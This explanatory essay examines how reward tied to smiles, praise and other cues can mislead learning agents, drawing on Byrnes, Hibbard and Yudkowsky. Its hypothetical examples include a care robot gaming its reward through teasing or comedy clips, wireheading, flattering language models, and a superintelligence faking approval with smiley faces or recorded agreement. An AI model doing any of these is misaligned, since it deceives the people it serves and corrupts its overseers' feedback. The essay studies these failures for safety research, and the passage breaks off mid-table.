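# How a built-in approval or pleasure reward can attach to flattery, smiles and other surface cues

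## How a built-in reward turns into a want

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, by trial and error. After the agent acts, it receives a number called the reward, and training makes it more likely to act in ways that brought high rewards. A reward is built in when the rule that produces it was fixed by designers or evolution rather than learned by the agent.

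An agent can have a built-in pleasure reward, which it gets when another person seems to feel good, or a built-in approval reward, which it gets when another person seems to think well of it. In *Reward Function Design*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that human brains contain both, which he calls Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Engineers have built simple versions into robots, and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed rewarding far more powerful machines for human happiness.

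The mechanisms behind all these rewards can detect only cues, such as a smile, a laugh or a word of praise. They cannot detect how another person's life is going, or what that person would approve of if she knew everything relevant. An agent that learns from these cues may therefore end up wanting the cues themselves.

### A robot that earns reward from smiles

A hypothetical home-care robot lives with an elderly client, fetches things for her, reminds her to take her pills and keeps her company. Its designers want her life to go well, but they cannot write that in code, so they write a rule about her face. Software scores each short stretch of video between 0 and 1 for how strongly she appears to smile. The robot's reward function gives 1 when the score passes 0.85, and 0 otherwise.

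The threshold of 0.85 comes from a smile detector that López Camuñas, Bustos and colleagues (2025), in *Experimenting with Affective Computing Models in Video Interviews with Spanish-speaking Older Adults*, ran on recordings of people over 60. Weber, Ritschel and colleagues (2018), in *How to Shape the Humor of a Robot*, built a robot that told jokes, pulled faces and made noises, and learned from listeners' smiles and laughter. The robot was not told which jokes were good. Its reward was the average of the listener's mean smile score and mean laughter score, both taken from the punchline to the end of the action. In the first of two sessions, the 12 students who met the learning robot scored significantly higher on smiles and laughter than the 12 who met a robot that chose its material at random.

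### From reward to want

In addition to a reward function, the home-care robot needs a world model and a value function. It builds the world model from experience and uses it to predict what will happen next. The patterns in that model are the robot's learned concepts, such as the kettle, the client's bad knee, dance music, the client in a cheerful mood, and a face with the corners of the mouth turned up. The value function estimates how much reward a situation or plan will bring, but its estimates are useless at the start of training.

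Suppose the robot puts on an old dance record. The client smiles, the detector outputs 0.91 and a reward of 1 arrives. The value function had predicted almost no reward, so the training procedure corrects it upward. Credit assignment is the part of learning that determines which concepts gain value from the correction. To a first approximation, these are the concepts active at that moment, which here include the record, the client's good mood and the shape of her mouth. Over many such episodes, the value function comes to rely on the concepts that predict the reward better than the others.

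The next day the robot has to choose between playing the record and sorting the pills. Its world model predicts where each plan would lead, its value function scores the two predictions, and the robot carries out the plan with the higher score. The reward function plays no part in this choice, because there is no smile yet for the detector to detect. Only after the robot acts does the reward function produce a number, which is used to correct the value function for next time.

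Reward and want are therefore different. The reward is a signal inside the agent, like a voltage on a wire. A want is a learned concept that has gained value, so plans that lead to it score well. The robot cannot want dance music before it has a concept of dance music, however much reward the music would bring. It can also keep wanting something that no longer brings reward, at least until corrections lower its value.

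Byrnes illustrates the gap with people who refuse to try a highly addictive drug. The drug would produce a large reward in their brains, but their choice depends on their value function, which gives the plan of taking it a low score. Some people with an addiction even take a medicine such as naltrexone, which in effect changes the reward to match what they want.

Textbooks often describe a reinforcement learner's goal as maximizing reward. That fairly describes the standard used in training, but it doesn't specify which concepts the trained agent has come to value. The agent may value the concept of reward itself. As Byrnes points out in *The Technical Alignment Problem* (revised in 2026), a value function that favors the reward signal itself fits every possible history of rewards. An agent that wants the signal has a motive for wireheading, which means producing the signal directly instead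 of bringing about the state of the world it was meant to track.

### From wellbeing to reward

The designers care about the client's wellbeing, meaning how her life is in fact going, whatever her face shows. The reward depends on it only through several steps:

wellbeing → felt emotion → expression → sensor reading → reward

Every arrow stands for a tendency, and every one of them can fail.

A person can feel good while things go badly for her. The client may enjoy a long afternoon of drinking brandy while an infection goes untreated, and she may hate the exercises that keep her able to walk. Even a perfect detector of her feelings would not reliably show how well she is doing.

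The link from emotion to expression has had much more study. *Faking It Isn't Making It* reports that psychologists broadly agree that smiling accompanies happiness more often than chance would predict, but that the relationship is weak and variable, and people can feel an emotion without showing it. *More than just smiling* reports on the facial expressions of 22 positive emotions. Eight of them, including amusement and excitement, characteristically involved smiling. The other fourteen did not, and five of those had no specific facial movement. The client could therefore be happy all day in one of those fourteen states without the robot receiving any reward.

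People also smile when they are not happy. *The role of emotion-related individual differences in enjoyment and masking smile judgment* describes an experiment with smiles that cover anger, sadness, fear or disgust. Participants judged genuine enjoyment smiles "really happy" more often than any of the masking smiles, so people can partly tell the difference, using signs elsewhere in the face. A detector that scores only the strength of the smile ignores those signs.

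The evidence closest to the robot's situation comes from López Camuñas and colleagues, who analyzed recordings of 78 Spanish-speaking people aged 65 and over talking with a simulated virtual coach. Human annotators marked the accompanying words as positive 34.0% of the time when software detected a smile and 33.3% of the time when it did not. The researchers suggest that many of the smiles were courtesy smiles, which keep a conversation going and express little about mood. The result suggests that smiles carry little information about feeling when an older person is being polite to a machine. It does not show that they carry none, because words are an imperfect measure of feeling and the detector made mistakes.

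Those detector mistakes occur in the step from expression to sensor reading. The smile detector was right on 77% of its test clips, which came from a public collection of celebrity videos. Some participants regularly scored between 0.8 and 1.0, while others stayed between 0.2 and 0.4. With a threshold of 0.85, the home-care robot would collect reward all day from one client and almost none from another, even if the two were equally content. Software that classifies whole expressions has similar trouble. When López Camuñas and colleagues ran such a program on the virtual-coach recordings, it often labeled faces as sad when human annotators had marked them as neutral or pensive.

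Even when a system reads a person's reaction correctly, the reward may not reflect it. In a study by Weber and colleagues, some listeners took a while to understand a joke and laughed after the measuring window had closed, so the robot received less reward than it should have. A programming fault could disconnect the reward from the reaction entirely, and so could an agent with access to its own reward code.

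Weber and colleagues expected later learning to cancel the effect of the mistimed laughs. This is reasonable for random errors, which slow learning down without pushing it in any particular direction. Errors that the agent can cause are much more serious. If teasing the client produces embarrassed smiles, and the detector scores them like happy ones, every embarrassed smile strengthens the teasing, and more training makes the problem worse.

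### From endorsement to reward

Now give the robot a microphone and a different rule, under which reward arrives when software classifies the client's words as praise. What the designers hope to track is her endorsement, the approval she would give with full information and without manipulation. The steps are these:

endorsement → expressed approval → sensor reading → reward

The client may thank the robot for looking after her pills out of habit, or because she does not know that it missed a dose. Expressed approval shifts for reasons that have little to do with merit. In a study by Weber and colleagues, half the listeners met the learning robot first and half met it second. When asked which robot they preferred, 54% chose the version they met last and 25% chose the one they met first.

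The software also makes errors. López Camuñas and colleagues tested a program that sorts speech into positive, neutral and negative. It often classified negative remarks as neutral, so a robot using it would miss many complaints. Its agreement with human annotators ranged from 0.25 for some speakers to 0.8 for others.

Approval has a further weakness that pleasure lacks, because it is a judgment about the agent and the agent supplies much of the information behind it. For example, the home-care robot writes the daily report that the client reads before she praises the robot.

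Byrnes thinks people are born with a drive of this kind. In *Symbol Grounding and Human Social Instincts*, he observes that small children crave admiration before it can do them much practical good. He also says he would be more pleased to learn that Tom Hanks admired him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could help him more. These everyday observations could have other explanations, but they fit a built-in reward better than a calculated strategy for getting help.

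### Two ways to go wrong

AI safety researchers sort the resulting failures into two kinds. Specification gaming happens when the reward function rewards behavior that the designers did not intend. The home-care robot games its specification if it skips the client's painful exercises and shows her comedy clips all day. The smiles are real and the detector works, so the robot is rewarded correctly under the rule, and the fault is in the rule itself.

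Rules like this often come from the designers' theories about what helps. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions tend to mix people's final goals with their beliefs about how to reach them. A designer who thinks that company cheers people up might add a bonus for every minute of conversation. The robot would then have reason to keep talking to a client who wants to sleep.

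Goal misgeneralization happens when an agent learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one in new situations. Suppose the robot trained with clients who smiled whenever they came into a tidy room, so its value function came to assign a high value to the concept "tidy room". The robot then moves in with a woman who keeps heaps of old letters on the floor, and it throws them out. She does not smile, so no reward arrives and the value function lowers its estimate for next time, but the letters are already gone. Byrnes stresses that the reward function corrects a plan only after the agent has carried it out, which is too late for some plans.

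Byrnes also calls these two failures outer and inner misalignment, though other writers define those terms differently. The categories fit less well for a robot that learns from smiles. Suppose that, by luck, the robot came to want the client's happiness, and so passed up an easy chance to earn reward with a fake smile. Its value function would then differ from its reward function, which counts as inner misalignment even though the designers would be pleased. A robot whose value function predicted the reward perfectly would value fake smiles as highly as real ones. Byrnes discusses the same difficulty for wireheading and concludes that a correction to the value function is good if it brings the agent closer to what the designers intended, even when it makes the predictions of reward worse.

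### The learning and steering parts of the brain

In *Two Subsystems*, Byrnes divides the human brain in the same way, into a Learning Subsystem, which takes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, and a Steering Subsystem, which consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. The Learning Subsystem begins life with more or less random outputs and builds its concepts from experience. The Steering Subsystem runs on circuits that the genome specifies, and one of its jobs is to send out rewards. In the home-care robot, the smile detector and reward rule correspond to the Steering Subsystem, and the world model and value function correspond to the Learning Subsystem.

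The scheme resembles the "triune brain", a discredited theory in which a newer, rational brain sits on top of an older, reptilian one, but Byrnes holds that the earliest vertebrates already had both of his parts. His account is still a hypothesis. A largely sympathetic essay in the magazine *Asterisk* calls it "far from validated in its details". The essay cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had stored many specific rules there. But these regions also regulate hormones, temperature and breathing, which alone could require many cell types. More direct support comes from work on mice that traced the distress of isolation to particular circuits in the hypothalamus.

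The hypothesis matters for AI because Byrnes expects future systems with human-level abilities to have the same two-part design. Programmers would write the steering part, and what they wrote would shape everything the system came to want. Many AI researchers expect large language models to reach human-level abilities without such a design, and the *Asterisk* essay concedes that if they are right, the theory would have little to offer AI safety. Byrnes argues that today's language models get most of their abilities from imitating human text, which makes them a poor guide to agents that learn mainly from reward. He adds that his warnings about reward functions would also apply to future language models if most of their abilities came from reinforcement learning.

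The steering part, whether evolved or programmed, has no direct access to the concepts in the learning part. The genome can wire a mouse to flee from a dark shape expanding overhead because a simple circuit can detect one, but it cannot wire people to feel hurt when an acquaintance's remark about politics implies that they are stupid. The neurons that represent such a remark take on their meaning only during a person's lifetime. People do feel hurt by these remarks, so if Byrnes is right, some signal must get from the learned concept to the built-in circuit.

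## What a built-in reward can sense of another person

The home-care robot's designers have to write its reward rule before training starts, when the robot has no concept of its client's wellbeing. They therefore can't simply replace the smile detector with a rule that gives reward whenever that concept becomes active. The concept forms later, as an unlabeled pattern of activity somewhere in the world model, and two robots running the same code in different homes would store it in different places.

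Evolution faced the same difficulty in connecting the brain's fixed circuits to learned patterns that have no labels. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem and compares a person's learned knowledge to a vast list of entries such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". You might be thrilled if Jun told you that Xiu thinks you are cute, but feel nothing if he said that Fang does. Both remarks come in through the ears and activate the same kinds of patterns, so the genome could not produce different reactions just by specifying which brain regions handle sound and which handle vision.

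A learning algorithm could find the patterns that stand for a friend's happiness only if some other signal corrected its mistakes. As Byrnes points out in *Symbol Grounding and Human Social Instincts*, a theory then has to explain how the brain computes that signal. The process has to start from things a circuit can detect before any learning, such as the outline of a face or the sound of a voice.

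### Byrnes's proposed circuit

Byrnes's circuit first detects that another person is there. He thinks that nearly all animals have innate detectors for their own species, because nearly all behave differently toward their own kind when they mate, fight, huddle or raise young. In humans, the detectors would respond to faces, voices, gait and touch. They would be crude; Byrnes describes the visual ones as detecting fairly simple patterns of blobs and motion. When a detector fires, it switches on a flag in the Steering Subsystem that roughly means "thinking of a person".

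A small learning circuit, which Byrnes calls a short-term predictor, then extends the reach of the flag. It takes learned patterns as input and predicts whether the flag is about to switch on. Its connections change in proportion to the error:

error = signal from the detectors − output of the predictor

After many meetings with a friend, the predictor responds to the patterns that stand for her, and its output can switch on the flag even when she is not in the room. This is one reason human concern can persist when cues are absent. Byrnes explains fear of spiders the same way. People get nervous when someone tells them there is a spider behind them, even though their built-in spider detector isn't detecting anything.

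The next step is to estimate what the other person feels. The Steering Subsystem cannot sense anyone else's pleasure, but it has direct access to its owner's, so a second predictor can learn which patterns in the cortex accompany that pleasure. Byrnes proposes that the flag briefly switches this predictor to estimating the other person's pleasure.

Suppose you notice your friend Zoe beaming at a letter. For a fraction of a second, the flag draws your attention away from your own body. The parts of your cortex that represent feelings no longer have to match what you feel, so they represent the feeling that fits the rest of the scene, which is Zoe's happiness. The predictor responds to that pattern as it would to your own happiness. Because the flag is on, the Steering Subsystem treats this response as Zoe's pleasure.

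The predictor must not learn during these moments. Otherwise, every time Zoe was happy and you were not, the error would weaken its response, and in time it would stop responding to other people's feelings. In Byrnes's design, it learns only while you are paying attention to your own body.

The circuit then has to turn Zoe's apparent pleasure into a reward. Byrnes adds a setting that is positive for friends and negative for enemies, and a measure of how important the encounter feels, which he identifies with a brief jump in physiological arousal. A simplified formula for the result is:

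reward = flag × friend setting × importance × apparent pleasure

The flag is 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off, and apparent pleasure is negative when the other person seems unhappy. Suppose the flag is on, importance is 0.5 and apparent pleasure is 0.8. A friend, with a setting of +1, produces a reward of +0.4. An enemy, with a setting of −1, produces −0.4, so it hurts to see him happy. If your boss feels twice as important as your neighbor, you react twice as strongly to her moods as to your neighbor's, even if you like them equally.

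Byrnes leaves open how the brain calculates the friend setting. He suggests that it drifts toward "friend" for people who bring good things, such as food when you are hungry.

### How one circuit could produce both rewards

Byrnes explains approval reward by proposing that the circuit fires most strongly when Zoe happens to be thinking about you, even though the formula contains no term for what she thinks of you. Eye contact strongly triggers the person detectors, and people who make eye contact with you are usually thinking about you. The same is true when someone turns to face you or walks up and says "hey". If the circuit produces most of its reward at such moments, you come to want people to feel good about you in particular.

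In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes sorts the circuit's rewards into four streams:

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: it feels good when she seems happy and bad when she seems to suffer | Approval Reward: it feels good when she seems pleased with you and bad when she seems displeased |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: it feels good when he seems to suffer | Provocation Reward: it feels good to pick a fight with him |

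Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward both depend on how the other person seems. If Zoe hides her grief well, the circuit responds as if she were happy. It also cannot detect the reasons for her feelings. Byrnes argues that the Steering Subsystem can use information about feelings because it has built-in signals for pleasure and arousal, but cannot use the fact that Zoe is looking at a saxophone because it has no concept of a saxophone. If he is right, the circuit responds to pleasure that coincides with attention to you. Zoe might be smiling at you because of the letter, or because you have misled her, and the circuit would produce the same reward as if she had good reason to approve of you.

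Byrnes also uses the circuit to explain why some people crave admiration but show little compassion. Someone who reacts reliably to eye contact but barely to a voice across the room would get most of her reward when others were attending to her. He predicts that people with low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, will care more about status relative to compassion, though he has not checked this.

He has changed one part of the theory. He used to think that people want approval from others in proportion to how much they admire those people, but he now thinks it depends on how important the encounter feels. His nine-year-old son longs to impress his parents, but hardly cared about the admiration of a four-year-old who idolized him. The anecdote fits both versions, since children tend to admire their parents as well as depend on them.

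Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors and the short-term predictors, and somewhat less so about how attention lets the brain read other people's feelings. He describes the circuit that turns those feelings into rewards as speculative and "oversimplified at best". Nobody has found the neurons for the person flag or the friend setting. Byrnes guesses the flag is in the hypothalamus, and suggests looking for it by finding the brain's innate face detector and following its outputs.

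Animal experiments do not settle the matter. Rats will free a trapped companion, but only one they are friendly toward, which is what a friend setting would produce. But Byrnes concedes that a simpler mechanism could explain why rats help each other, since a rat might just find another rat's happy squeak rewarding. That rat's reward would respond to a surface cue, as the home-care robot's does to a smile.

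### How often happy people smile

Whether the mechanism is Byrnes's circuit or a simple smile detector, it needs visible signs that accompany feelings. Psychologists have measured how closely such signs match feelings, often using correlations, which are 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly.

Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed an analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. The analysis compared people's faces during happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise with the expression traditionally linked to each emotion. The average correlation between the strength of the emotion and the strength of the expression was 0.31. On average, the expected expression appeared in only 22% of emotional episodes, with a range of 11% to 35% across individual emotions.

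A later analysis, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021), found similar results. The average effect size for how often the complete expression occurred with the emotion was 0.13, rising to 0.23 when partial expressions were also counted. The intensity of the emotion and the intensity of the expression had a correlation of 0.30, which means that differences in emotion account for about 9% of the variation in expression. These figures are averages over all six emotions, so none is specific to smiling.

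Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions. A published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. According to the reply, the link between emotion and expression was stronger than 76% of the effects that earlier meta-analyses had found in personality and social psychology, and up to one and a half times as strong as the average social-psychology effect. Both sides can be right about the numbers, because an effect can be large by the standards of social psychology and still be a poor guide to what one person feels at one moment, which a reward mechanism would have to detect.

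The link also depends on the kind of good feeling, since amused people smile much more reliably than people who are happy in other ways. Reisenzein, Studtmann and Horstmann (2013), in *Coherence between emotion and facial expression*, collected laboratory studies that followed the same person through a series of stronger and weaker feelings. For amusement, the average correlation between feeling and smiling was between 0.56 and 0.73. For other positive feelings it was much lower:

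| What participants responded to | Average correlation between feeling and smiling |
|---|---|
| Jokes, cartoons and funny films | 0.56 to 0.73 |
| Emotional pictures | 0.04 for men and 0.36 for women in one study, about 0.30 overall in another |
| Emotional sounds | about 0.20 |
| Happy scenes they imagined | 0.19 |
| Emotional words | about 0.10 |

The methods differ somewhat, since many of the amusement studies used human ratings of smiles, while the others recorded electrical activity in the smiling muscle. But the gap is wide, which suggests that a robot rewarded for smiles would get a fairly good signal of whether its client finds something funny and a poor one of whether she is content.

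Even when people are amused, they often don't smile. In the studies that Reisenzein and colleagues reviewed, single jokes made 57% of participants smile, an unexpected funny event made 90% smile or laugh, and a clowning experimenter made everyone smile.

Company also affects how much people smile. Barrett and colleagues describe two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. Only 8 of 55 winners in the first study and 25 of 119 in the second gave a Duchenne smile, which lifts the corners of the mouth, raises the cheeks and wrinkles the skin around the eyes. All eight in the first study were interacting with someone at the time. Engagement with an audience predicted these smiles better than how happy the fighter said he was.

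Making the robot's detector look at the client's eyes would probably not help much, although many people regard the Duchenne smile, which wrinkles the skin around the eyes, as the mark of real enjoyment. People can produce Duchenne smiles on purpose when they are not happy. *"Smiling Eyes" Likely Don't Signify True Happiness After All* (Spice, 2021) reports on research at Carnegie Mellon University suggesting that the wrinkles reflect how intense a smile is, not whether the person is happy.

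Some newer studies have found stronger links between smiling and reported happiness. In *Synchronous Smiles and Hearts*, pairs of people meditated together while software measured their smiles, and those who smiled more reported feeling happier afterward. But how much people smiled also depended heavily on the type of meditation. Those who gazed at each other had an average smile score of 13.7, compared with 2.9 for those doing another paired meditation.

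The most striking results come from averages over many people. Poh, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Smartphone monitoring of smiling as a behavioral proxy of well-being*, analyzed 405,448 short clips that phones recorded of 233 American adults over a week. Smiling was lowest on Monday and peaked on Sunday. This weekly pattern correlated at 0.92 with the happiness other Americans reported in a national poll.

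That figure comes from seven data points, one per day, and compares one group's smiles with another group's answers. It does not show that a particular participant was happy when she smiled. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* reports a similar result for reactions to 2,185 videos: viewers' average expressions predicted their average feelings very well, although individuals varied a great deal. Averaging works because one person's hidden joy and another's polite smile tend to cancel out. The home-care robot has only one client, so it cannot average over people. A system that served millions could, but averaging would not remove errors that the system itself caused.

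### Animals that respond to artificial cues

Built-in detectors can respond fully to a cue even when its usual source is absent. A gosling learns to follow a conspicuous object that it sees between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching. In nature this is almost always its mother, but goslings without a mother have followed boots and boxes. In *Symbol Grounding and Human Social Instincts*, Byrnes suggests that a crude visual detector picks out anything roughly mother-like during those hours and trains a predictor to recognize it. The predictor then stops learning, so a gosling that has learned to follow a boot stays attached to it.

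An artificial cue can work better than the real thing. Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's yellow bill, and the parent brings up food. In experiments published in 1950, the biologists Niko Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck showed chicks various models to test what sets off the pecking. A thin red rod with white bands near its tip drew more pecks than a realistic model of a gull's head. Biologists call an exaggerated cue like this a supernormal stimulus.

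In 2009 the biologist Carel ten Cate went back to the original reports on the color of the spot and found that chicks in Tinbergen's early tests had pecked more at a black spot than at a red one. Tinbergen blamed his procedure, which had shown them the red spot more often than the other colors, and adjusted the numbers. Later accounts presented the adjusted preference for red as what he had observed. Ten Cate and his colleagues then ran new tests, which supported Tinbergen's adjustment.

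These experiments show how little it may take to trigger a built-in detector. If a reward depended on the gull chick's detector, a painted rod would trigger the reward. But pecking and following are innate responses, so the experiments do not show that an animal learned to want the cue for its own sake.

People also react to imitations of other people. Byrnes mentions that some people feel strong concern for teddy bears. Psychologists rely on such reactions in experiments. In *Defining Social Reward*, Stijovic, Siegel and colleagues reviewed 276 human experiments on "social reward" and found that 49% used faces and 39% used smiles. In 79% of the experiments, the reward appeared on a screen. By contrast, 85% of the 108 animal experiments used another live animal.

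We therefore learn more from the human experiments about how people respond to cues than about how they respond to someone's actual wellbeing. The experiments also don't show whether the reward is built in. Stijovic and colleagues explain that some researchers think people are born with a preference for happy faces and touch, while others think these become rewarding early in life because they come with food and shelter.

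### Flattery that people know is empty

Praise that reflects no judgment of the person receiving it is an artificial cue of approval. In *Silicon Sycophants* (1997), B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass had 41 people work on a task with a computer. One group received praise they believed reflected their performance, a second received praise they had been told was unrelated to it, and a third received neutral feedback. Compared with the neutral group, the people who got empty praise felt better, thought they had done better and liked the computer more. Their responses were similar to those of the people who thought the praise was sincere.

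The experiment was small, with 41 people in three groups. Daniel Johnson, John Gardner and Janet Wiles ran a larger version with 158 students in 2004 and found the effect only among those with a lot of computer experience. These students also tended to believe that the computer was telling the truth, so they may have been responding to what they took to be a real judgment, and not to the words alone.

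In *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010), Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta compared people's immediate and considered reactions to advertising. They showed participants a leaflet in which a clothing store complimented their sense of style and invited them to shop there. The store plainly knew nothing about them and wanted their money. Participants rated the store lower because of this when they had time to think than when they had to answer quickly, but their quick reactions had more influence on what they did later.

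People therefore reacted favorably even though they knew the compliment was worthless. We would expect this if a fixed circuit responded to signs of approval while the rest of the brain worked out what they meant. But ordinary learning could also explain it, since most people have spent years hearing compliments from those who like them. None of these experiments measured reward in the brain, so their results do not show whether the response is built in or learned. They do show that people can respond favorably to praise even when they have been told, or can easily see, that there is no real approval behind it. This also matters for language models that flatter their users.

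## The proposal to reward machines for human happiness

Bill Hibbard proposed giving a reward like the hypothetical home-care robot's to machines far more intelligent than people. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), he expected intelligent machines within about a hundred years and wanted regulations requiring them to love all humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, replied that a machine built to this plan might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. The two argued for years, and other writers still take sides.

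### Hibbard's plan

Hibbard started from the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm. He thought any such laws would be ambiguous, and he worried about a superintelligent lawyer looking for loopholes. Animals learn their behavior from built-in values such as eating and avoiding pain, and Hibbard concluded that engineers should likewise choose a machine's built-in values and let it learn its behavior from them.

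Under his plan, engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learned to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then wire the finished recognizer into a more intelligent machine, which would receive positive reward when people were happy and negative reward when they were unhappy. This is a pleasure reward like the home-care robot's, except that the engineers train the detector on examples and it uses voices and body language as well as faces.

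Hibbard also suggested rewarding the machine for predicted future happiness and for measures of quality of life, such as health and wealth. That would help in the case of the client who enjoys drinking brandy all afternoon while an infection goes untreated.

Hibbard saw that a careless formula could reward killing. Suppose three people's happiness is 8, 6 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, so the average is 5. If the unhappiest person dies, the survivors' average is 7, so a machine rewarded for average happiness gets more reward if she dies. He wanted the machine to resemble a mother who values each of her children and gives the most attention to the one who needs it.

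Hibbard made these ideas more specific in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004). Dead people would still count in the average, at the lowest possible value. In the example, the average after the death would be (8 + 6 + 0) / 3, or about 4.7, so the death would lower the machine's reward. Unhappiness would also count for more than happiness.

The proposal would also give heavy weight to long-term happiness. Reinforcement learning programs usually set this weight with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step it lies in the future. A reward 50 steps away counts for about 0.5% of its full value with a factor of 0.9, and about 95% with a factor of 0.999. A home-care robot with the lower factor would have little reason to make its client do painful exercises that keep her walking next year.

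The largest change was to let the recognizer keep learning. In the 2001 plan, its training ended before engineers wired it in. By 2004 Hibbard thought continued learning was safer, because intelligent machines would change the world the recognizer had to interpret. He proposed two sets of learning processes. One would learn to recognize humans and their happiness, and would be rewarded when people agreed with its judgments. The other would learn how to act, and would be rewarded for human happiness as judged by the recognizer.

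The design is circular because the agreement would come from whatever the machine already recognized as human. If the recognizer wrongly counts a chatbot as a person, the chatbot's agreement helps train the recognizer and may strengthen the mistake. If the recognizer fails to count some real people, their objections have no effect on it. Hibbard compared his design to the way people keep learning to read one another, but on Byrnes's theory people also have innate detectors for other humans, which learning does not replace.

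### The smiling faces

In 2006 Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, circulated a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He used Hibbard's 2001 plan as an example of technical failure, in which code runs as written but does not do what its programmers think it does.

Yudkowsky imagined a neural network (a program that learns by adjusting many internal numbers to fit examples) that had learned to distinguish smiling human faces from frowning ones. He asked whether it would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling person. If so, a superintelligent machine that got its reward from the network could collect a great deal of it by covering the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

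Yudkowsky supported the argument with a story about the US Army, which he retold in the blog post *Magical Categories* (2008). In that version, researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then classified another 100 photographs without a mistake. When the Pentagon tried the network on its own photographs, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to detect the weather.

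The tank story probably never happened. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never found an original source. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions from the early 1990s onward, and they disagree about almost every detail. The tanks are American in some and Soviet in others, and the misleading clue may be clouds, shadows or film processing. One person remembered hearing a version in 1984 that had pigeons instead of a neural network.

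The tank story probably began with a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked in the 1960s. Fredkin told Yudkowsky in 2013 that he had heard a talk about detecting tanks in pictures, and had suggested from the audience that the program was only distinguishing bright pictures from dim ones. There is no sign that anyone confirmed his suspicion. The talk may have concerned work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, whose research group removed differences in overall brightness from its images.

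Similar cases that are better documented tend to be milder. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* cites a program that identified cars with 57% accuracy on the image collection it was trained on and 36% on another. It also cites an older type of classifier that recognized horses partly by the copyright watermarks on the photographs. A recognizer can learn the wrong clue, but the tank story exaggerates how much this usually reduces its accuracy.

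Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on the story. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, each either on or off, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. Each way of dividing those images into "smile" and "not a smile" is a different possible concept, so the number of concepts is 2 raised to the number of images. People could label only a tiny fraction of the images for a training set, and a vast number of concepts would fit those labels equally well.

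In his example, the training set has three smiles labeled as positive, and frowns, cats, a boat and a car labeled as negative. These labels fit a concept that includes only human smiles, but they fit one that also includes smiley faces made of molecules equally well, because the training set contains none of those. Which concept the machine learns depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of its learning method to prefer some concepts over others that fit equally well.

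The count of possible concepts shows that labels alone do not determine what a machine learns, but it doesn't follow that the machine will probably learn something bad. Almost all of those concepts are arbitrary lists of images that no practical learning method would learn. The same count applies to programs that recognize cats, and those programs work well on new photographs.

### The exchange of 2006

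Hibbard objected on June 5, 2006, in a mailing-list message titled *Re: Two draft papers*. He wrote that he had never proposed using the army's kind of neural network, and that Yudkowsky should have criticized the 2004 design instead of the one it replaced. He also argued that people able to build a superintelligence could build a recognizer more accurate than any human, and that tiny molecular pictures would certainly not fool it.

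Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called Yudkowsky's assumptions contradictory because the imagined machine is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not to distinguish a tiny smiley face from a human face.

In a reply on June 6, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that the machine is its code, so it does not review the code and reject it if the result seems foolish. He added that while the machine is weak, it cannot make molecular smiley faces, so nobody gets the chance to teach it that they don't count. Once it can make them, people's frowns are only a few negative examples against an enormous number of positive ones.

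On June 12, Yudkowsky distinguished telling two things apart from classifying them. Any program can tell a photograph of a tank from a photograph of a forest, because the pixels differ. Classifying them also requires knowing which difference matters, and the photographs don't contain that information. If the army had wanted a cloud detector, a network that learned to find tanks from the same photographs would have failed. A superintelligence could therefore notice every difference between a smiley face and a human smile and still classify both as positive.

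Yudkowsky thought the 2004 design had the same fault. A machine rewarded for people's agreement might build tiny speakers that played sounds of agreement with its definition of happiness.

Three days later, Hibbard answered that people agree almost unanimously about what is human, and that a machine rewarded for classifying things as people do would learn to share their judgment, as people learn it from one another. He rejected the fixed recognizer of 2001 and said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence with it. He did not promise that the new design would be safe, because he thought nobody could prove a machine would stay friendly forever and the most anyone could offer was a better chance.

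The appeal to consensus is a good answer to the molecular smiley face. Nobody thinks one is a person, and a machine could learn this from ordinary examples of human judgment. The appeal helps less when technology creates cases on which people have no settled view. Yudkowsky's example was Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged woman whose life support was publicly disputed. A machine could not have learned what to do about her from pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece, because nobody then was on life support. Hibbard's answer also assumes that the machine will gain agreement by judging well, but it might instead gain it by influencing the people who agree.

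### Three different failures

The two men often talked past each other because "smiley faces" can refer to any of three failures. Better recognition solves only part of the problem:

| Failure | How it could affect the home-care robot | Would better recognition help? |
|---|---|---|
| The recognizer mistakes a drawing for a face | A poster of a smiling woman brings reward | Yes for ordinary images, but much less for images chosen to fool the recognizer |
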